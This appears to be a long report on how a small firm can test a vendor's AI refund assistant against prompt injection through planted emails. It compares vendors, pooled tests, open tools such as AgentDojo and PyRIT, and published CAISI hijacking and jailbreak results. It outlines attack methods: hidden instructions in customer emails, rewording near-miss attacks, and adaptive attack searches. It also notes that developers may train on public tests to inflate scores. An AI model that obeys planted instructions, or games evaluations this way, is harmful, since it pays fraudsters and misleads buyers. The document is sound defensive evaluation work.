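DSIT estimated that the UK had 524 suppliers of AI assurance in 2024. Only 84 of them specialised in it, while 225 were AI developers. Assurance covers advice and training as well as tests, so the number who could send planted emails to a refund assistant is certainly smaller. The firm should check that the supplier doesn't sell the model it would be testing.

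A small organisation can't rely on a certificate to identify good testers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that existing certificates in AI assurance are hard to judge, and that none is issued by a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. A consortium is preparing a certification scheme for practitioners. WiredGov's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information testers need, so the scheme itself is still some way off.

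The most useful substitute is *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, published in February 2026 by OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. The guide is meant to help buyers tell real adversarial testing from superficial jailbreak tests. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes the guide's warning signs. They include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that examine only what the model writes, not what it does.

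Good signs in a tester include reproducible attacks that span several messages, custom tests that find something new, and people who confirm the serious findings. OWASP also wants reports to explain technical failures in terms of damage to the business, and it warns against scores that nobody can trace to a method.

The guide addresses security chiefs and procurement departments, and the mail-order firm has neither. Its owner could reduce the criteria to a few questions:

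- Can you show us an attack you designed for another client's product, with the client's name removed?
- How will you check whether the assistant paid the refund, as opposed to saying that it would?
- Which person confirms each success before it goes into the report?
- Will we get logs that let someone else repeat the attack?
- Where do our customers' emails go, and when do you delete them?

The last question matters because a testing supplier may pass the emails to another company's model. A supplier that uses a standard scanner can still answer this question well, so the firm should give more weight to the first two.

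usd's *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026), from a German company that sells security tests, calls the guide solid but finds faults in it. One is that OWASP divides products into simple and advanced ones, although a "simple" chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger real actions. The mail-order assistant is a good example, since it looks like a chatbot and can send out £50. usd also thinks the guide gives automated tools too much prominence compared with experienced testers. usd sells the time of experienced testers, though the competition in Nasr and colleagues' study, where people did better than the automated search, supports its point.

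One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that clients often ask about their own legal liability for this kind of work and hire outsiders partly to avoid the risk. A mail-order firm shouldn't rely on that, because it will still need the vendor's permission whoever sends the emails.

At £5,000, five days of testing would cost more than eight years of the firm's subscription. That price looks more reasonable for a firm that depends heavily on AI. PPC Land's *one in three small business owners raided personal savings* (2026) reports a survey in which small firms spent an average of $10,600 a year on AI. The survey came from Clarify Capital, which lends to small businesses and may benefit if they appear short of money.

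### Pooling with other buyers

The vendor's other customers have the same problem. If ten of them shared the cost of the £3,855 test, each would pay about £390. The group would also be worth £6,000 a year to the vendor, compared with £600 for a single customer, so its request for a staging copy or a repair would be harder to ignore. A trade association or the vendor's user group, if it has one, could organise this.

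Pooling has two difficulties. If the group publishes the result, customers who didn't pay will benefit too, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. Customers also set up the assistant differently. A shared test could cover the parts their setups have in common, and each firm would then send perhaps 20 emails to its own version.

Existing schemes have mostly pooled expertise rather than small buyers' money. In 2025 Singapore's media and technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation (the body behind Project Moonshot) ran a Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot produced case studies and practical lessons, one of which was not to expect suitable test data to be ready-made, but it produced no public ranking or pass mark that a buyer could look up. Singapore followed it with a continuing "sandbox"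 open to other organisations, which is probably the nearest model for a scheme that small firms could join.

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, pools the cost of writing tests. Its AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, sends a model thousands of prompts across 12 hazard categories and grades it from poor to excellent. No small firm could afford to write a test of that size. But the prompts are mostly the kind a user might type, such as requests for help with a crime, so a grade of "excellent" would be little evidence of whether an assistant obeys instructions in a stranger's email.

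According to its roadmap, the UK government has set aside £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways to assess highly capable systems. A fund that paid for ten mail-order firms to test one assistant would be much cheaper per firm, but the roadmap doesn't include one.

### Relying on published results

Looking up independent results takes about an hour. The firm asks the vendor which model the assistant uses, then searches for prompt-injection tests that a university, a government institute or a security company has run on that model.

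The result will describe the model alone, without the vendor's filters and refund tool. If attacks often succeeded, the firm can ask what the vendor has added to stop them. If they rarely succeeded, the firm has a reason to keep the product on its shortlist but still doesn't know how the finished assistant behaves. Schwartz and colleagues, one of whom works at MLCommons, write that even the most comprehensive benchmarks give only a partial view of what happens in real use.

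| Route | Cost to the mail-order firm | Best reason to choose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | About £1,000 by hand, £3,855 with software | Tests the firm's own settings | Staff may miss what an expert would find |
| Hired firm | About £5,000 for five days | Skilled attackers | The buyer can't easily judge the skill |
| Pooled test | About £390 each for ten firms | Bargaining power with the vendor | Somebody has to organise it |
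| Published results | An hour | Quick warning about the underlying model | Covers a different system |

It would be sensible for this firm to spend an hour reading published results first, then a week running its own test. If it finds any failures, it could show them to the vendor's other customers and propose sharing the cost of a larger test. Hiring an expert makes sense before the firm raises the refund limit to, say, £500.

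### A one-week plan

One employee can do this with an email account and a spreadsheet. Before the week starts, the firm needs the vendor's written permission and a staging copy. The plan covers only refunds, which make up half of the 200 scenarios in the rewritten claim.

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| Monday | Write down the claim, the product version and the number of successes that would contradict the claim. Send five genuine refund requests and confirm that the assistant pays them. |
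| Tuesday | Choose ten real customer messages of different types and remove the personal details. Combine them with ten ways of hiding an instruction to make 100 emails. |
| Wednesday | Send 20 of the emails to a copy with the filters off, to see whether any work. Send the first 50 to the normal copy and check the refund records after each one. |
| Thursday | Send the other 50. Take the five failed emails that came closest to working and reword each one up to ten times. |
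| Friday | Repeat every success, with a colleague watching. Write the result in one paragraph and send the details to the vendor. |

At £200 a day this costs £1,000. The employee should record Thursday's rewordings separately, because they show what a persistent fraudster might achieve and don't belong in the count out of 100. If the vendor can't supply a copy with the filters off, the firm can still run the test, but a week without a successful attack will be much weaker evidence.

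Writing 100 emails takes most of a day, at about four minutes each, while sending and checking them takes just over three hours. If the firm can spare someone for two more days to write another 200, the extra £400 or so is well spent, because 300 failed attacks would support a claim about three times as strong as 100 would.

The figures in the next table assume 100 emails different enough to count as independent.

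| Claim | What the week can settle |
|---|---|
| A planted email can obtain a refund | Settled if one succeeds and somebody can repeat it. Not disproved if none does. |
| "Blocks 99% of prompt injections", for single emails like these | Contradicted by four or more successes. If none succeeds, the true rate could still be almost 3%. |
| At most 1% of the 200 agreed scenarios fail within 20 tries | Contradicted if three of them fail, since the claim allows two. The week can't confirm it. |
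| The vendor has repaired a particular flaw | Largely settled, with a few more hours of old and reworded emails after the repair. |
| The assistant protects customers' addresses | Not tested. |
| A skilled or well-funded attacker would fail | Not settled. |
| This assistant is safer than a competitor's | Not settled, unless the difference is very large and the firm repeats the week on both. |
| The next version will be as good | Not settled. |

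The test reliably catches bad products but often misses mediocre ones. Testers would almost certainly reach four successes against an assistant that fails on 10% of such emails. They would do so about three times in four if it fails on 5%, and only about one time in three if it fails on 3%, which is three times the advertised rate.

The firm should decide on Monday how it will respond to each possible result. One confirmed refund is enough reason for an employee to approve every payment until the vendor repairs the flaw, even though one success in 100 matches the rate the vendor advertised. If no attack succeeds, the firm can reasonably leave automatic refunds on, with the £50 limit unchanged, and check the refund records each week.

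## Whether open tools change the balance between developers and evaluators

The mail-order firm can download much of the software that government institutes use to test the largest AI models, and it costs nothing. The hopeful argument about these tools has three steps:

1. Free tools make a first test cheaper, so more buyers check a claim before relying on it.
2. If the developer disputes the result, anyone can rerun the test with the same software and settings, so nobody has to take either side's word.
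3. Once enough people use the same tools, buyers and regulators have a common method and can ask every vendor for comparable results.

Open tools make a first test cheaper. The firm's £3,855 budget pays a programmer for three days to connect an existing tool and write the refund check. If she also had to spend four weeks writing the software that generates, sends and records the attacks, the test would cost about £10,000 more.

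The attacking model may not have to be expensive either. Bousetouane found that a small model running locally could put meaningful pressure on agents built on much larger models, although a large model was still needed to check subtle cases. A small model is therefore useful for a cheap first test, but Google DeepMind's experiment with Gemini 4 Argon showed that a stronger attacker may succeed where smaller ones fail.

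### How public bodies use open tools

The best evidence for the hopeful argument comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. In January 2025, it wanted to measure how easily planted instructions could hijack an agent, and its staff started from AgentDojo instead of building a new test. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, they spent several days fixing bugs, connecting AgentDojo to Inspect and adding more serious attacks, such as getting an agent to run a stranger's program. They then published the improved version for anyone to use.

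CAISI has since used Inspect to check developers' claims about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek's own results showed its V4 Pro model performing about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the difference.

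On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. DeepSeek may have prepared for the public tests, or the private test may measure something V4 Pro is worse at. V4 Pro also did worse than Opus on a public hacking test that DeepSeek hadn't reported, so at least part of the gap between DeepSeek's claim and CAISI's results comes from which results DeepSeek chose to publish. DeepSeek's claim was about ability, but the reasons for the gap also apply to claims about robustness.

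CAISI's results on robustness have varied a lot between models. In September 2025 it tested three older DeepSeek models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of them, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow planted instructions as agents built on leading American models.

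GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a test that drew on 31 public hijacking attacks and used whichever had worked best on each model in practice runs. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked for working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. Z.ai had published no figures of its own on hijacking or safeguards for a buyer to check.

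CAISI is independent of DeepSeek and Z.ai, but it isn't neutral between American and Chinese companies. The US government directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement of the 2025 results quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI's fairly favourable report on GLM-5.2 is slight evidence that it treats Chinese models fairly, but anyone who distrusts CAISI can download the same models and test them.

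*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), an independent study published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's V4 Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons and terrorism. This suggests that the US government didn't invent DeepSeek's weakness, though it doesn't confirm CAISI's 94% figure, which came from an older model and different requests. Neither test directly reran a disputed robustness result, which would be better evidence for the hopeful argument.

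The evidence for a common method is also mixed. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of agents by public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. The participants took 148 of the 158 tasks from seven public datasets, including AgentDojo, and Kenya wrote the other ten. Singapore ran the main tests with Moonshot in nine languages, and speakers of each language checked the results.

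A shared tool made the joint exercise possible, but the participants still had to rewrite many tasks, build simulated tools for the agents and translate everything. Only France and South Korea ran their own variations, so most participants shared the method without running the models themselves. The exercise was about testing methods, and the two agents are called "Model A" and "Model B", so a buyer can't use it to choose a product.

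Talluri points out that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust without specifying how to test them, and that the same model can look robust or vulnerable depending on the test method. If a regulator asked every vendor for "results from an open tool", each could choose the tool and settings that made its product look best.

### When developers train on the test

A developer can download AgentDojo as easily as a tester can and train its model on the published attacks. This training improves the model's score but doesn't necessarily stop new attacks.

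Evaluators usually respond by keeping some tests private and writing new attacks, and CAISI's work supports this approach. In the January 2025 experiment, the strongest attack included with AgentDojo hijacked an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the testers had set aside. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they weren't designed for. AgentDojo's simulated workplaces were still useful even though its original attacks had become too weak.

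CAISI took the same approach with GLM-5.2. After the public attacks failed, it used private software to search for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the American closed models. A report that covered only the public attacks would have made GLM-5.2 look invulnerable to hijacking.

Public attacks are still worth running, because developers don't always prepare for them. Struppek and colleagues found that a public jailbreak for V4 Pro's predecessor worked on the new model without changes.

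Keeping tests private, however, weakens the second step of the hopeful argument. Outsiders can't rerun CAISI's hijacking test in full because they don't have the test data or the software that searches for attacks. DeepSeek could fairly complain that it has to take CAISI's word, just as buyers usually complain that they have to take developers' word.

Evaluators can partly solve this by publishing the software, settings, scoring rules and a few of the attacks, and sharing the rest confidentially with a second evaluator. They can publish the remaining attacks after replacing them. Readers would still have to trust evaluators, but not only the one that ran the first test.

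The mail-order firm has a small advantage because its employee can write attacks based on the firm's own customer messages. These attacks are new to the vendor until the first test, and the firm doesn't need a research budget to produce them.

### Attackers can use the tools too

Fraudsters can also download PyRIT. Talluri accepts that people could use Auto-ART to find and exploit weaknesses, but argues that withholding such tools wouldn't prevent attacks, because the techniques are already published. In Talluri's view, it would only stop defenders from finding out how exposed they are.

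This is a good argument against keeping tools secret, but software saves more work than it implies. Talluri cites an experiment in which an AI agent broke 75% of defences for image classifiers when researchers presented them as tidy exercises, but only 13% when it had to work with the original research code. The attack techniques were public in both cases, so turning a published idea into a working attack on a real system took skill that the agent mostly lacked. A ready-made tool replaces some of that skill for people who don't have it. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, so this barrier is probably lower now, even without the tools.

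Talluri also describes precautions in Auto-ART, such as reporting results in a format meant for security teams and linking them to repairs instead of further attacks. These seem unlikely to deter anyone, because a criminal can read the same report and ignore the repairs.

A better reason for releasing the tools is that defenders can use them earlier and in private. The vendor can run garak on its assistant as often as it likes before the product goes on sale, and fix what it finds. A fraudster has to attack the live product, where the vendor may notice several hundred strange emails, unless he can practise on his own account. This advantage disappears if the vendor never runs the tool.

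It also makes sense to treat general tools differently from working attacks on a particular product. CAISI published its repaired version of AgentDojo but keeps its newer hijacking test private. Releasing a program that can send 4,000 emails helps many testers and gives a fraudster only modest new help, whereas releasing the one email that gets £50 out of this vendor's assistant would mostly help the fraudster.

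### Open-weight and closed models

Open tools don't give an evaluator access to a model or time to test it, and they can't make a developer fix anything. SecureBio, for example, had four days with one OpenAI model, and better software would not have given it more. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because their developers have already given up control over access and time.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai couldn't suspend its account. To measure the full abilities of several closed models, by contrast, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off. Members of the public can't get those versions. The same software therefore lets an evaluator do much more with an open-weight model:

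| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Run a list of attacks | On the evaluator's own computers | Through the developer's service, if its terms allow |
| Keep the version fixed | The evaluator saves a copy | The developer has to agree |
| Calculate attacks from the model's internals | Yes | Only with the developer's help |
| Test the model without outside filters | Yes | Only if the developer supplies such a version |
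| Let someone else rerun the test next year | Yes, with the same copy | Only if the developer still offers that version |
| Repair a flaw for every user | No, because old copies remain in use | Yes, if the developer chooses to |

The last row shows a serious disadvantage of open weights. If an evaluator finds a jailbreak in a closed model, the developer can change its service for everyone at once. Z.ai can release a better model, but it can't recall the old one. People who run an open-weight model themselves can also remove its refusals altogether, by changing the weights or retraining it. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse the model.

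That limits what a test can show about jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, but it matters much less for prompt injection, where the user is the victim. A vendor that builds a refund assistant on GLM-5.2 has no reason to remove the model's resistance to planted emails, so the hijacking result is still useful to the vendor and to the mail-order firm.

CAISI also warns that results could differ for the versions that Z.ai, DeepSeek and other companies run as online services, especially in tests of security and safeguards. If the vendor adds its own filters and refund tool, the firm is again testing a closed product, even though anyone can inspect the underlying model.

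Easier access also affects what gets published. Anyone with enough computing power can spend months looking for flaws in an open-weight model, while most evaluators can test only the public version of a closed one. A longer list of known flaws might mean only that more people have looked. Comparisons such as CAISI's, which run the same tests on both kinds of model, are a better guide than counting reported flaws.

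### Who owns the tools

Companies that sell AI control several of the best-known tools for testing it. This is the position in late 2026:

| Tool | Who controls it | How that came about | Does the owner sell AI products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Nvidia | A professor at the IT University of Copenhagen released it in 2023, and it later moved to Nvidia | Yes |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Microsoft released it in 2024 | Yes |
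| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | The Institute released it in 2024 | No |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | OpenAI bought the company in 2026 | Yes |
| Robust Intelligence's software | Cisco | Cisco bought the company in 2024 | Yes, including AI security products |

Promptfoo is the clearest case of a developer buying a tool that people use to test its products. It is open-source software for evaluating and red-teaming applications built on language models. OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase on 9 March, subject to the usual closing conditions, and Promptfoo's project page now describes it as part of OpenAI. Reports differ on how many large companies use it. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that its users include teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, which would be more than 125 companies. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool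 used by Fortune 500 companies* gives the number as "30-plus".

OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents. This could do a lot of good, since many firms that would never set up a test might run one that comes with the product. But a customer's test of an OpenAI agent with OpenAI's tool on OpenAI's platform isn't independent, and a vendor could easily describe it as if it were.

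The new owner could also stop developing attacks that expose weaknesses in its own models, or give rivals' products less support. OpenAI has promised to continue the open project, and the founders say it will support many providers' models. The project would lose users if OpenAI dropped that support, because many firms use models from several companies. Still, these assurances are only statements of intent and aren't part of the licence.

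Promptfoo's MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software, as long as they keep the licence notice. If OpenAI closed the project tomorrow, a tester could keep using her copy. Other programmers could also create a fork, a separate version developed from the last open one under another name. CAISI's version of AgentDojo is a fork, though CAISI made it to improve the original.

Promptfoo's licence doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish the next version, fix bugs or add new attacks, which matters because attacks go out of date. Promptfoo had 23 staff when OpenAI bought it. A few volunteers could keep a fork running but would struggle to keep it up to date. The licence also doesn't cover online services. According to the research firm Sacra, the free version limits the number of red-teaming probes.

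The type of open licence also matters. garak was first released under the GPL, which required anyone who distributed a modified version to share its source code. It now uses the Apache licence, which lets a company keep its modifications secret. Nvidia still publishes garak and released a new version in September 2026, but any company could build a stronger edition and sell it only to its own customers.

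In July 2026 Nvidia and more than 35 partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open tools for securing AI. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* lists Microsoft, IBM and Cisco as members and notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not joined. The alliance therefore includes the companies behind garak, PyRIT and ART, but not the owner of Promptfoo or the developers of many of the closed models that people most want to test.

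As part of the alliance's launch, Nvidia released NOOA, a framework meant to make agents easier to test and audit, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open software, joined the alliance and could provide some continuity if a company lost interest. The alliance spreads control among companies, but many of its members sell AI or the equipment it runs on, so it is not independent of the industry.

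A tester can protect herself with fairly little effort by saving the exact version she used and running part of the test with a second tool that has a different owner, such as Inspect alongside PyRIT. Running both on a system with known weaknesses would also reveal an attack that had stopped working because of a bug, age or a new owner's priorities. If the code is open, anyone can then compare the versions to see what changed.

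### What still needs a contract or a law

Open tools can remove the developer's advantage in software and method. The balance can shift further for an open-weight model, because an evaluator with enough skill and computing power can test it for as long as she likes and publish the results without asking for access.

For a closed product like the mail-order assistant, the firm needs a contract that gives it a staging copy, a fixed version and the right to tell other customers what it found. A better version of PyRIT wouldn't provide any of these. Evaluators of the largest closed models need similar rights, but they rarely have a customer's bargaining power, so the rights would probably have to come from law. An obligation to respond matters just as much, because the Belfer researchers rarely found a documented response to outside findings.

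Tools can still make those rights easier to win and enforce. A vendor can dismiss one customer's complaint about refunds, but it would have more trouble dismissing a log that ten other customers can reproduce with free software. A regulator could use the same log as evidence.

Companies have little reason to fund long-term maintenance of tools that no AI company controls, or private collections of new attacks that several evaluators can use, so governments could help by paying for both. Inspect shows that a public body can produce a good tool. Rights of access and repair should come first, though, because evaluators already have usable software but often lack permission to use it on the systems that matter most.
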